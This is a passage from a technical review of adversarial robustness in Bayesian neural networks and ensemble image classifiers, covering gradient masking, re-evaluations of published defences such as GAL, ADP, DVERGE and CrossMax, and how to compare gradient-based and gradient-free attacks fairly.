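| Ordinary training | 1.1% | 8.0% | 4.7% |

The networks for MNIST and Fashion MNIST were small convolutional networks, and those for CIFAR-10 were ResNet-18s, a standard larger design. All had over 92% accuracy without an attack. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, the ordinary network did slightly better than every BNN.

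Feng and colleagues credit the first negative result to Arno Blaas, whose 2021 Oxford doctoral thesis compared an HMC network with an ordinary one on MNIST and Fashion MNIST and observed no difference in robustness.

### Whether the gradient pointed anywhere

If the 2020 networks had been close to the theorem's ideal case, correcting the formula wouldn't have helped the attack. The theory pairs each network with a partner that agrees with it on the data but has the opposite gradient at right angles to the data. Both partners give a clean image the same probability $p_i$, so these opposite gradients get equal weight and cancel in either formula. Scaling down the logits wouldn't have helped either. Softmax is nearly linear when the logits are small, so the attack roughly follows the average gradient of the logits, which under the theorem should vanish at right angles to the data.

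FGSM gives the best evidence on whether the gradients were flat, because it uses only the gradient at the image itself, where the theorem applies, whereas PGD takes gradients after its first step at points that may lie off the data manifold. The corrected FGSM attack lowered accuracy to 11.6% on the re-evaluated HMC network, and from 99.3% to 21.4% on Feng and colleagues' own HMC network.

A change of 0.3 per pixel is large enough that it might cause errors in any direction. Feng and colleagues have a control that rules this out for their own HMC network. They mixed clean digits with digits to which they had added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and had the model decline to answer on its least certain images. The accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%, was 99.95%, which is possible only if the noise caused errors on at most about 6% of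 the noisy digits. FGSM caused errors on nearly 80%, so the signs of the gradient carried information, and this BNN's gradient wasn't too flat for an attacker to use.

How well this network represents an exact posterior is another matter. Feng and colleagues trained it on 10,000 digits, discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100, with 20 steps of size 0.001 between one sample and the next. HMC moves the weights as if they were rolling with random velocities. If those velocities have a variance of 1, the usual choice, a weight that the data leave undetermined moves by about 0.02 between samples and by about 0.2 over the whole set of 100. Under a prior with a standard deviation of 1, the exact posterior would let it range over most of the interval from −2 to 2. Opposite gradients can cancel only if the samples contain both partners, and a chain that starts with such a weight at 0.5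 has little chance of reaching −0.5. The test shows that a BNN trained with a short HMC run has a usable gradient, which is some way from showing that the exact posterior has one. (The description may also not match the network in the results, since the appendix gives an accuracy of around 96% for this run and the results table gives 99.26%.)

### Noise that looks like flatness

Too few sampled networks can also make a BNN's gradient look useless. An attacker who draws a handful of networks gets a noisy gradient, and the BNN then classifies the finished image with a fresh draw. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, worked out when such an attack fails. For a classifier whose margin $M$ is a straight line in the input, a perturbation $\delta$ leaves the label unchanged if

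$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{M(x)}{\|\nabla M(x)\|_2 \,\cos\alpha}$$

Here $M$ is the margin under the networks that make the prediction, and $\alpha$ is the angle between the attacker's direction and the one that lowers this margin fastest. If $\alpha$ is 90 degrees or more, no perturbation in the attacker's direction works, however long it is. Drawing more networks for the attack makes the angle smaller.

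A rough calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows by how much. Let $m$ be the length of the expected gradient, and let $v$ be the variance of the individual networks' gradients around it, added up over all pixels. An attacker who averages $s$ networks lowers the margin, on average, by this fraction of what the expected gradient would achieve:

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2 + v/s}}$$

If the gradient of a single network is about ten times as long as the average of those gradients ($v = 100m^2$), an attack that uses one network achieves 10% of the full effect, one that uses ten achieves 30%, and one that uses a hundred achieves 71%. The formula doesn't include the number of networks used in the prediction, which agrees with Däubener and Fischer's conclusion that this number has no influence on robustness.

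The same formula gives a way to tell noise from cancellation. Increasing the number of samples $s$ keeps strengthening the attack if $m$ is small but nonzero, and doesn't help if $m$ is exactly zero.

Noisy gradients weakened the original attack on Adv-BNN, the adversarially trained BNN. *Adv-BNN* (2018) drew one network per attack step, on the assumption that the errors would average out over many steps. Roland Zimmermann's *Comment on Adv-BNN* instead averaged gradients over multiple networks at each step. The model's accuracy on STL-10 then fell from 37.6% to 30.3% at a radius of 0.035, and from 21.1% to 8.6% at 0.07. An ordinary adversarially trained network, whose training settings Zimmermann had improved, scored 30.6% and 10.8% at the same radii. Zimmermann averaged the gradients of separate losses, a formula that Feng and colleagues reject, so the 8.6% figure may still overstate the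 model's robustness.

Noise can't explain the 2020 results in the same way. That study's attacks almost always failed even though it averaged each gradient over 250 networks, while Feng and colleagues averaged over only ten and their attacks succeeded on nearly every image.

Däubener and colleagues avoided sampling by setting every weight to its posterior mean, which gives a single ordinary network. They ran FGSM on that network and tested the resulting images on the BNN. This worked about as well as FGSM with five sampled networks on MNIST and seven on Fashion MNIST, and on MNIST it took 88 milliseconds per batch instead of 366. It is a transfer attack whose substitute anyone with access to the posterior can build without further training. Like other transfer attacks, it can overfit to the substitute. PGD on the mean network gave worse results on the BNN because it exploited details of that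 one network.

### One model that needed a substitute

Corrected gradient-based attacks were enough for every BNN in Feng and colleagues' main comparison, but in one of their re-evaluations the gradient was still a problem after they fixed the code.

The model was a ResNet-50 with Monte Carlo dropout that distinguished cats from dogs. Smith and Gal had used it in 2018 to argue that a BNN's uncertainty can reveal adversarial images. Their evaluation contained the double softmax and two unrelated errors. One of these clipped noisy images to the range 0 to 1 although their pixel values ran from 0 to 255, which left them nearly blank. With all three errors corrected, the model's uncertainty detected adversarial images no better than chance. But when Feng and colleagues monitored PGD on this model over 40 rounds, its gradients were shrinking. So they switched dropout off, attacked the resulting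 fixed network, and used the images from that attack as the starting point for another 40 rounds on the model with dropout. The combined attack reduced the model's accuracy to 2% at a radius of 0.039.

This is a small piece of evidence for real gradient masking in a BNN, which a substitute network got around. Monte Carlo dropout is a crude approximation to a posterior, so the masking is weak evidence about Bayesian averaging itself. Still, given this result, the re-evaluation doesn't show that gradient-based attacks are sufficient for every BNN.

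### The genetic search reconsidered

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, a genetic search fooled HMC networks on up to 40% of the images that had survived PGD. That result is evidence of masked gradients only if the PGD attack was sound. Feng and colleagues didn't examine the code for this experiment, so we can only infer a fault in it, but there are good reasons to suspect one.

Yuan and colleagues averaged the gradient over sampled networks and ran the attack for only 5 rounds. Yuan's two coauthors, Wicker and Laurenti, had also worked on the 2020 study whose code contained all three faults. They also helped develop a 2021 method for training BNNs to be certifiably robust, and Feng and colleagues found the double softmax and the averaged gradients in its code too. In the 2021 work, an HMC network appeared to keep 40% accuracy on Fashion MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.1$. Feng and colleagues put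 the correct figure at around 6%, though they may have measured this on their own HMC network rather than by rerunning the 2021 experiment.

PGD worked on some networks in the genetic-search experiment, since it reduced the SWAG networks' accuracy on MNIST to about 10% and beat the genetic search on most of the Fashion MNIST networks. But rounding affects only networks with very large logits. If the HMC networks had such logits and the others didn't, PGD would have failed on the HMC networks alone, just as it would have if their gradients had cancelled. The success of the substitute attack also fits this explanation, because the substitute was trained separately and may have had smaller logits.

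Some of the genetic search's advantage may therefore reflect a faulty or weak PGD baseline. A corrected PGD attack on the same HMC networks at $\epsilon = 0.1$ would settle this. If less survived that attack than the roughly 57% that survived the genetic search, the genetic search would have no advantage.

### What the re-evaluation leaves standing

Feng and colleagues accept that the theoretical argument about vanishing gradients is correct in the limit. Their only objection is that it doesn't seem to describe trained networks. They tested HMC on a network that had, by their count, 100,000 parameters, and they say that larger ones would need supercomputer-grade hardware. They call the robustness of larger BNNs trained with HMC "an open question".

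Whether BNNs are more robust at small radii is less settled than the main results suggest. At $\epsilon = 0.3$ on MNIST, every network without adversarial training fails, so the test couldn't have detected a moderate Bayesian advantage. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at smaller radii, varying the prior, the learning rate, the weight decay and the length of training. Robust accuracy depended heavily on these choices and on the random seed, and the BNNs had no marked advantage over ordinary networks. But the plots show the highest and lowest accuracy at each radius, and such wide ranges could easily hide a difference of a few points.

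The best remaining evidence for the Bayesian side is the later table by Bortolussi and colleagues, in which an HMC network kept 86.4% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at $\epsilon = 0.1$, compared with 33.4% for an ordinary network. Feng and colleagues cite this paper among those they refute, but they re-evaluated the 2020 figures, and the code excerpts they print appear to come from the older repository, while the later paper links to a new one. The later paper's VI network did much worse under PGD than the 2020 one, as one would expect if part of the attack had been repaired, although the paper doesn't mention a repair. Its equations still average the gradients of separate losses, so the 86.4% could be too high, and no corrected figure for that network is available. The original researchers don't appear to have published a reply to the re-evaluation.

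HMC kept one advantage over the other BNNs, which was that its uncertainty better separated adversarial images from clean ones. Feng and colleagues mixed clean and adversarial digits in equal numbers and again let each model decline its least certain cases. If every adversarial image fools the model, average accuracy is 87.5% for perfect detection, 50% for random rejection and 12.5% if the model rejects all the clean images first. The attack first changed the predicted label, then lowered the model's uncertainty over 40 more rounds. The HMC network scored 60.2%, while the other BNNs scored between 17.5% and 27.3%. This is weak support for Gal and Smith's argument that a better posterior is less confident away from the data. On Fashion MNIST the HMC network scored 41.3%, still ahead of the other BNNs but worse than random rejection.

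## Ensembles and the gradients of their members

In an ideal BNN, the posterior makes the members' gradients cancel. An ordinary ensemble has no posterior to do this, and its members often share weaknesses. Several research groups have therefore trained the members to differ, in some cases by making their input gradients less similar. Doing so can hide a weakness without removing it.

### Plain ensembles

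Researchers often test plain ensembles, whose members differ only in random seed, with FGSM alone, as Goodfellow and colleagues did. This can make the ensembles look much more robust than they are. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) used a plain ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks as their CIFAR-10 baseline. At $\epsilon = 0.02$, its accuracy was 36.5% under FGSM but only 6.6% under ten iterations of PGD.

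In these tests, adding members raised accuracy under PGD at $\epsilon = 0.01$ from 23.4% with three networks to 37.4% with five. The PGD attack was weak, though, so part of that gain may come from a gradient that is harder for the attack to follow.

Ensemble members that are nearly copies of one another probably add less robustness. In *Bayesian Low-Rank Learning (Bella)*, Doan, Shamsi and colleagues (2024) built lightweight ensembles by making several small changes to a single pretrained network. They report that these match full ensembles in most respects, but not in adversarial robustness.

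Some ensembles pick a member at random for each query instead of averaging. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that PGD worked well on such an ensemble when the members shared an architecture and had ordinary training, because the same adversarial images fooled all of them. A more diverse random ensemble resisted this PGD attack, which didn't average over the random choice. Under AutoAttack, however, the diverse ensemble's accuracy was slightly below the average robust accuracy of its members, so diversity had stopped the PGD attack without making the ensemble more robust.

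### Two members with opposed gradients

An example with two members and two input coordinates shows how this can happen. Let the attacker change the coordinates by $a$ and $b$, each by at most 0.2, and let the members' margins be

$$M_1 = 1 - 20a - 6b, \qquad M_2 = 1 + 20a - 6b$$

An attacker who targets the first member raises both coordinates by 0.2. That member's margin falls to $-4.2$, but the other's rises to 3.8, so the attack doesn't transfer. An attack on the second member fails on the first in the same way. The gradients of the two margins are $(-20, -6)$ and $(20, -6)$. Their cosine similarity is $-0.83$, where $-1$ would mean exactly opposite directions. Their average, $(0, -6)$, is less than a third as long as either.

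Raising $b$ alone by 0.2 brings both margins to $-0.2$, even though the pair looks well protected on all these measures. Both members are then wrong, so averaging and voting also give the wrong prediction. FGSM finds this perturbation from the averaged gradient, which is small but points in the right direction.

Replacing $-6b$ with $-50b^2$ in both margins makes FGSM miss the weakness as well, because the two gradients now cancel exactly at the image, as in the earlier example with a single input. An attack on either member still doesn't transfer to the other, but changing $b$ by 0.2 brings both margins to $-1$.

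Low transfer between members also doesn't imply low transfer from a substitute model. A substitute trained on the ensemble's predictions approximates the combined output, which is $1 - 6b$ in the first version of the example. The substitute's gradient points along $b$, the direction in which both members fail.

### Pushing the gradients apart

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, train the members to have misaligned gradients. For each training image they compute the cosine similarity between every pair of members' loss gradients and combine the results into the gradient alignment loss (GAL):

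$$\text{GAL} = \log \sum_{i<j} \exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x L_i, \nabla_x L_j)\big)$$

GAL is a smooth approximation of the largest cosine in the set. The training loss is the members' average cross-entropy plus 0.5 times GAL. Kariyappa and Qureshi also replace ReLU units with leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope for negative inputs, because ordinary ReLUs leave too many zeros in the gradients for training with this penalty to work well.

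They name $-1$ as the ideal cosine, but only two members can reach it. With $N$ members, the largest pairwise cosine can't be lower than $-1/(N-1)$, which is $-0.25$ for the five that they use. The reason is that if each gradient is scaled to length 1, the squared length of their sum is

$$N + 2\sum_{i<j} \cos(\nabla_x L_i, \nabla_x L_j)$$

and this can't be negative. When every cosine equals $-1/(N-1)$, the sum is exactly zero. So if the gradients also have equal lengths, an ensemble that minimises GAL has an average gradient of zero, as in the second version of the example. Trained ensembles don't get that far, but even five gradients at right angles have an average only 45% as long as each of them.

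Kariyappa and Qureshi claim robustness only to transfer attacks. They made adversarial images using a separately trained ensemble of five networks, then tested the target ensemble on them. For ResNet-20 members on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 0.03$, the strongest of five attacks left a plain ensemble with 8.6% accuracy and the GAL ensemble with 50.0%. At $\epsilon = 0.09$, the figures were 3.2% and 11.7%. GAL training lowered accuracy without an attack from 88.9% to 84.0%.

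The improvement at the smaller radius is large, but GAL may not account for all of it. Kariyappa and Qureshi write that they also trained the diverse ensembles on noisy copies of the images, but they don't mention noise for the plain ones. An attacker who knew about the defence could also train a substitute with GAL, and they leave for future work the question of how well adversarial images made on diverse ensembles transfer.

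The GAL paper didn't measure the defended ensemble's accuracy under white-box, score-based or decision-based attacks. It counted how many perpendicular directions lead to an adversarial example and found fewer for GAL ensembles, but the directions it tested were built from the signs of the loss gradient. If averaging makes the gradient less informative, this count falls even when the number of adversarial examples hasn't changed.

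*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proposes a related score, the gradient diversity rating, and finds that ensembles with a higher rating are more robust. To the extent that the attacks in such a test follow gradients, gradient masking would also produce this kind of correlation.

*TRS* (2021), short for "transferability reduced smooth", tackles the weakness in the second version of the example, where the gradients say nothing about what happens farther from the image. It proves bounds on how often an attack on one model also fools another. These depend on the cosine similarity of the gradients and on a smoothness constant $\beta$, the smallest number for which

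$$\|\nabla_x L(x_1) - \nabla_x L(x_2)\|_2 \le \beta\,\|x_1 - x_2\|_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs. A small $\beta$ means that gradients change slowly, so gradients at right angles at the image stay roughly at right angles nearby. Without smoothness, two models can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still have decision boundaries that run arbitrarily close together.

The training method therefore penalizes the members both for having similar gradients and for lacking smoothness. If the curved term in the example is written as $-cb^2$, the label changes at $b = 0.2$ when $c$ is above 25, so a penalty that kept $c$ below 25 would make the pair robust to changes in $b$. This robustness would hold against Square Attack as much as against PGD.

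The theory applies less directly to trained networks. Its bounds use the lowest and highest cosine similarity over all possible inputs, which nobody can compute for a large network, and training penalises similarity only around the training images. In the experiments, TRS does better than six other ensemble methods, including GAL, under eight white-box attacks. This is good evidence that adding smoothness to gradient diversity helps, but weaker evidence of how robust the ensembles are, because smoothness also makes the gradient easier for an attack to follow. The comparison may therefore understate the advantage of TRS over a rival whose gradients are masked.

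### Diverse predictions

Pang, Xu and colleagues make the members' predictions diverse instead of their gradients. All members should agree on the correct label but disagree about which wrong labels are plausible. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training, minimises

$$\sum_{k} L_k \;-\; \alpha H(\bar f) \;-\; \beta \log V^2$$

Here $L_k$ is the cross-entropy of member $k$, and $H(\bar f)$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. $V$ is the volume spanned by the members' vectors of wrong-label probabilities, each scaled to length 1. It is largest when the vectors are at right angles, which happens when no two members give any probability to the same wrong label.

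In the ideal solution that Pang and colleagues derive, three members with ten labels and $\alpha = 2$ each give the correct label a probability of about 0.59. Each member divides the other 0.41 equally among three wrong labels, to which the other two members give zero probability. A wrong label such as "truck" then gets about 0.14 from one member and zero from the others, for an average of 0.046. An attacker seems to need a large change in these probabilities to make the ensemble answer "truck".

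But ADP constrains only the predictions on the training images, not how fast those predictions change with the image. Three members can rank the wrong labels differently on a picture of a dog and still all switch to "truck" after the same small perturbation.

On CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 0.01$, ADP had 48.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 23.4% for the plain ensemble. Most of the gain came from the entropy term, since training with that term alone gave 43.2%. Clean accuracy was slightly higher with ADP. The main experiments include white-box attacks and transfer between members, which ADP reduced. They don't include score-based or decision-based attacks.

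Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attacks hadn't converged. One sign was that the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start, often did more damage than PGD. Another was that ADP kept 30.4% accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.02$, compared with 27.8% for an adversarially trained model. (The second figure is for BIM and the first for PGD. Under PGD the adversarially trained model did better, with 32.8%, but under BIM the comparison still favours ADP, 31.0% to 27.8%.)

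The step size explains both the suspicion and much of the result. The attacks took ten steps of $\epsilon/10$, so no pixel could move by more than $\epsilon$ in total. BIM starts at the original value and can just reach the edge of the permitted range. PGD starts at a random point in that range, so a pixel that starts $\epsilon/2$ below its original value can end no more than $\epsilon/2$ above it. Even if every step goes in the right direction, PGD covers on average only three-quarters of the distance from the original value to the edge.

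Tramèr and colleagues attacked the released model at $\epsilon = 0.01$ and strengthened the attack in stages:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack, B&B, on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several runs of B&B | 0% |

The B&B attack, by Brendel and Bethge, starts from a misclassified image, as Boundary Attack does, but uses gradients. Breaking ADP therefore didn't require a gradient-free attack, and most of ADP's apparent robustness came from testing it with a PGD attack whose steps were too small and too few. Mild gradient masking may explain the last 7% of images, since B&B computes its gradients at the decision boundary instead of near the original image.

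*Beware the Black-Box* chose to re-test ADP because an attack through a substitute model should fail if training for diversity prevented transfer. This is stricter than testing transfer between members, because the substitute learns from the whole ensemble.

### Different features

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, conclude that neither ADP nor GAL makes ensembles robust, because neither measure of diversity corresponds well to the weaknesses that members share. They measure those weaknesses directly, starting from the idea of a non-robust feature. Such a feature is a pattern in the pixels that helps predict the label but means nothing to a person, and a small perturbation can change it.

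The method first isolates what one member is sensitive to. Take a picture $x$ of a cat and a picture $x_s$ of a dog. The trainer searches for an image $z$ within $\epsilon$ of the dog that produces nearly the same activations as the cat at layer $l$ of member $j$:

$$x'_j = \arg\min_{z} \|f_j^l(z) - f_j^l(x)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The result looks like a dog to a person, but member $j$ takes it for a cat. The trainer then teaches every *other* member to call it a dog. Member $i$ minimises

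$$\sum_{j \ne i} L_i(x'_j, y_s)$$

where $y_s$ is the label "dog". The members take turns, and the trainer picks a new layer at random for each pass through the data.

This is a form of adversarial training in which each member learns to resist the images that fool the other members but not the ones that fool it. Members can therefore keep using non-robust features, as long as they use different ones. Yang and colleagues report that clean accuracy falls only slightly, that attacks hardly transfer between members any more, and that robustness to attacks transferred from models outside the ensemble improves as the ensemble grows.

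There is more reason to expect real robustness from DVERGE than from GAL. DVERGE's training images lie up to $\epsilon$ from the originals, so training corrects the members' predictions away from the original images, while GAL changes only slopes at the training images and their noisy copies. But each DVERGE training image is designed to fool a single member. An attacker with the weights, or with enough queries, can look for a perturbation that fools several members at once, like the change in $b$ in the two-member example. Yang and colleagues recommend adding adversarial training where white-box robustness matters, which suggests that they don't expect diversity alone to provide it.

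Later methods continue this approach. *LOTOS* (2024) trains for diversity layer by layer, using orthogonality. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), which summarises the field, still traces the approach to misaligned gradients. It describes newer work that adds adversarial training against a range of public models, and other work that saves time by training on weaker attacks. Training on weak attacks is risky because it has produced masked gradients before.

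### Combining weak defences

Diversity can also come from combining different defences. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked three such combinations. For each combination, they found adversarial examples for every correctly classified image in a sample of 100. They used Euclidean distance to measure how much each image had to change.

- **Feature squeezing** compares the predictions for an image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if they disagree. On MNIST the average perturbation was 1.38 without a defence, 3.86 against colour reduction alone and 4.76 against the combination.
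- **Specialists+1** combines one general classifier with specialists that each know only some of the labels, which makes 21 networks for ten digits. The attack got all the relevant networks to agree on a wrong label chosen in advance. The perturbation had to be 81% larger than for a single network.
- **Three independent detectors** of adversarial images together raised the perturbation on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 to 0.18.

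Colour reduction removes the gradient, because a small change to a pixel usually rounds to the same value. He and colleagues instead followed the gradients of the other two branches and checked each candidate against the full detector. On CIFAR-10 this attack beat the combination with a perturbation of 0.601, while the attack on colour reduction alone needed 0.945. An image that gets the same wrong label in all three versions also defeats colour reduction, so the combination can't be the weaker defence, and the attack on colour reduction alone must have missed smaller perturbations.

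He and colleagues suggest that combining detectors fails because adversarial examples transfer between them, but their data only partly support this. Images made to evade one detector evaded another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair. An attack on all three together succeeded on every image, even though transfer between some pairs was low. *ATHENA* (2020) argues that two or three weak defences are too few and that many diverse ones can complement each other. The failure of the 21-network ensemble is some evidence against this, although its members were less varied than ATHENA's, which were each trained on differently transformed images.

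Tramèr and colleagues also broke two ensembles besides ADP. In the first, each network predicts one bit of a code, and the ensemble chooses the label with the nearest code. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% at $\epsilon = 0.031$ and nearly 40% at $\epsilon = 0.5$. A sound attack could not leave accuracy that high at 0.5, because an attacker can then turn every picture the same uniform grey. The original attack failed because a chain of logarithms and exponentials made the gradient numerically unstable. After Tramèr and colleagues removed those steps and made a few refinements to PGD, accuracy at 0.031 fell below 5%. The second ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among networks with different numerical precision. PGD on their averaged probabilities reduced its accuracy to 1.5% at $\epsilon = 0.031$.

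*REGroup* (2020) is one of the few papers on ensemble defences to run gradient-free attacks. It tests its defence with SPSA and Boundary Attack, and concludes from the good results that the defence doesn't mask gradients. That conclusion is too strong for a method that combines rankings, because a small perturbation often leaves every ranking the same, and SPSA with short probes then measures no change in the output. Boundary Attack is a better check if it had enough queries.

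### Ensemble everything everywhere

The most prominent recent attempt, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), builds an ensemble from the layers of a single network. The paper reports that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the image can often still be classified as a dog from the network's intermediate layers, so the attack again transfers poorly between members.

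The defence has three parts. First, it makes copies of the image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarges them to the original size and stacks them as one input. Each copy gets random noise, a random shift of up to 3 pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. Second, a separate linear classifier reads each of several layers and produces its own logits. Third, a rule called CrossMax combines these logits:

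1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all its logits, so that no layer can dominate with large numbers.
2. Subtract from each label's scores the highest score that any layer gives it, so that no label can win through a single layer.
3. For each label, take the median of the remaining scores, or the $k$-th highest, and predict the label with the highest result.

Suppose an attacker has fooled one layer of three into seeing a car:

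| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Layer 3 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Average | 3.7 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −4 |

The average is wrong because of one extreme logit, and CrossMax (here with the median) still answers "cat".

The same steps make the gradient less useful. As long as layers 1 and 2 both rank "cat" first, the CrossMax score for "cat" is 0 whatever the image, so its derivative is zero and doesn't show an attacker how to lower it. The scores for the other labels have gradients, but each depends on whichever layer supplies the middle value, and that layer can change from one step of the attack to the next.

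Fort and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned a ResNet-152 without adversarial training and reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255. Adding some adversarial training raised these to about 78% and 51%, which would have beaten the best published results by 5 and 9 points. They also used CrossMax to combine the outputs of ten separately trained ResNet-18s. On CIFAR-10 at 6/255, this gave 17 times the robust accuracy of averaging the outputs. Both attacks in that test follow gradients, so the result doesn't show whether the gain comes from real robustness or gradient masking.

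Another argument for the model's robustness is that changing an image by following the model's gradient made it look like the target class to a person, as it does for many adversarially trained models. A masked gradient seems unlikely to produce such an image.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found clear signs of gradient masking. When they plotted the loss around an image, the surface was full of spikes. Fixing the defense's random choices made it much smoother, although a local minimum remained that could trap an attack. As a test, they also retrained the model's last layer so that every image was sure to have an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should then always succeed, but the original attack succeeded only 60% of the time.

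For their own attack, they replaced CrossMax with a simple average, ran PGD on that version and transferred the resulting images to the real defence. The table shows how accuracy fell as they added to the attack.

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD on the full defence, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the version without CrossMax, transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
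| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more draws, more steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The second attack used PGD with an adaptive step size. Its radius was three times the actual limit at first, then twice the limit, and equal to the limit only for the last 40% of the run.

The drop from 54.0% to 32.6% is the most relevant result here. Both attacks targeted the same weights, and the only important change was taking the gradient from an ordinary average instead of from CrossMax. As with Yuan and colleagues' HMC networks, attacking through a substitute found adversarial examples that an attack using the defence's own gradient had missed. The evaluators built this substitute from the defence itself, so it is far better than one an outsider could train from queries. Zhang and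 colleagues report no separate figures for Square Attack or any other query-based attack, so the defence's robustness to those is less certain.

The first version of the re-evaluation reported even lower accuracy because of a bug. Its attack ran in stages and measured each stage's perturbation limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, which allowed perturbations ten times too large. Fort found the error, and the figures above are corrected. The researchers now save the finished images and check them with a separate program, which would catch this kind of error in any attack.

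The corrected figures come from 100 images per dataset, with ten runs each because the model is random. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hadn't released their larger models or the adversarially trained ones, so the re-evaluation covers the models behind the 62% and 48% figures but not those behind the claims of 72% and 78%. The larger models without adversarial training probably wouldn't do much better, since they use the same CrossMax rule and random inputs. The adversarially trained models could well be more robust.

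### Decision trees

Ensembles of decision trees, such as random forests, are the extreme case of a flat gradient, because their input gradient is zero almost everywhere. Each tree compares one input value at a time with a threshold, so its output is constant between thresholds and jumps at them, where the gradient doesn't exist.

Suppose three trees vote on whether a digit is a 3 or an 8. The first votes for 3 if pixel $p$ is below 0.5, the second votes for 3 if pixel $q$ is below 0.35, and the third votes for 8. An image with $p = 0.45$ and $q = 0.2$ gets two votes for 3. FGSM, PGD and ZOO measure a slope of zero and leave the image unchanged, which gives a robust accuracy of 100%. But raising $p$ by 0.06 flips the first vote and changes the label. Any search that moves pixels by 0.1 has a good chance of finding this change, and HopSkipJump can find it from the labels alone.

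Trees also allow an exact answer. Their output depends only on which thresholds each pixel lies between, so at $\epsilon = 0.1$ there are only two cases for $p$ and one for $q$. A real ensemble has far too many combinations to list, but an integer-programming solver can rule out most of them in groups. If the solver finishes, it returns either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists within $\epsilon$. On large ensembles it may take too long, and the evaluator must then rely on a search, which gives only an upper bound, as with a neural network.

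## How to compare the two kinds of attack fairly

When Square Attack fools the same BNN on more images than PGD does, the cause may be gradient masking, or PGD may have been run with a worse loss, fewer sampled networks or a thousandth of the compute. A fair comparison removes those differences, so that the attacks differ only in how they choose the next image to try.

### One target for every attack

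Every attack should try to fool the averaged prediction, because that is what the BNN outputs, and should measure its progress in the same way. Let $\bar p_k$ be the averaged probability of label $k$. An average of probabilities has no logits of its own, but its logarithm can take their place, because

$$\mathrm{softmax}(\log \bar p)_k = \frac{\bar p_k}{\sum_j \bar p_j} = \bar p_k$$

An evaluator who passes $\log \bar p$ to a standard attack package therefore avoids the double softmax without editing the package. All the attacks can then try to lower the same margin:

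$$M = \log \bar p_y - \max_{k \ne y} \log \bar p_k$$

Like ZOO's log-probabilities, this margin keeps its slope when the BNN is nearly certain. The evaluator has to compute the logarithms from the networks' logits, because very small probabilities round to 0. If one attack used this margin and the other used rounded probabilities, rounding could explain the gap between them.

If every attack also uses the same fixed set of 100 networks, noise can't explain any gap that remains. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar check for randomised defences in general, confirming that attacks succeed when the randomness is fixed. The second set of networks, used to check the finished images, should preferably come from a separate HMC chain.

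If the BNN has to redraw its weights for each query, the attacker needs enough draws per step. One test is to double the number of draws and see whether accuracy falls. Feng and colleagues found no need for more than 10, but their attacks already succeeded on nearly every image. The test matters more for a BNN that stays accurate under attack.

### Equal effort

Running 40 steps of PGD on 10 sampled networks takes about as much compute per image as 1,200 forward passes, while a Square Attack on the average of 100 networks can take a million passes. With the same compute, PGD could run from about 830 different starting points on each image. If one start in a hundred leads to an adversarial example, a single run has a 1% chance of finding one, while 830 runs will almost always find at least one. This has happened in practice with the logit-pairing networks, which PGD broke only after many restarts.

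A comparison at equal compute can be unfair if one attack is still improving when it stops. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of iterations to check that the success rate doesn't rise, and plotting success against iterations. When comparing attacks, it is better to plot success against the number of forward passes, because a comparison at a single budget can favour either attack.

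### Counting the survivors

Suppose PGD and Square Attack each leave 60 of 100 digits correctly classified, so each breaks 40. If they break the same 40, 60 digits survive both attacks. If they break entirely different digits, only 20 survive both. If the attacks succeed independently of each other, about 36 survive both. Accuracy under each attack alone is 60% in all three cases.

An image should therefore count as robust only if every attack fails on it. With $c_a(x) = 1$ if the model still classifies $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't,

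$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \min_a c_a(x) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_x c_a(x)$$

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the left-hand side. The right-hand side is the accuracy under the single most successful attack, which would be 60% here.

The overlap also gives the share of PGD-resistant inputs that the gradient-free attack breaks, which is the most direct measure of whether robustness carries over. In the example, the gradient-free attack could break anywhere from 0 to 40 of those 60 inputs.

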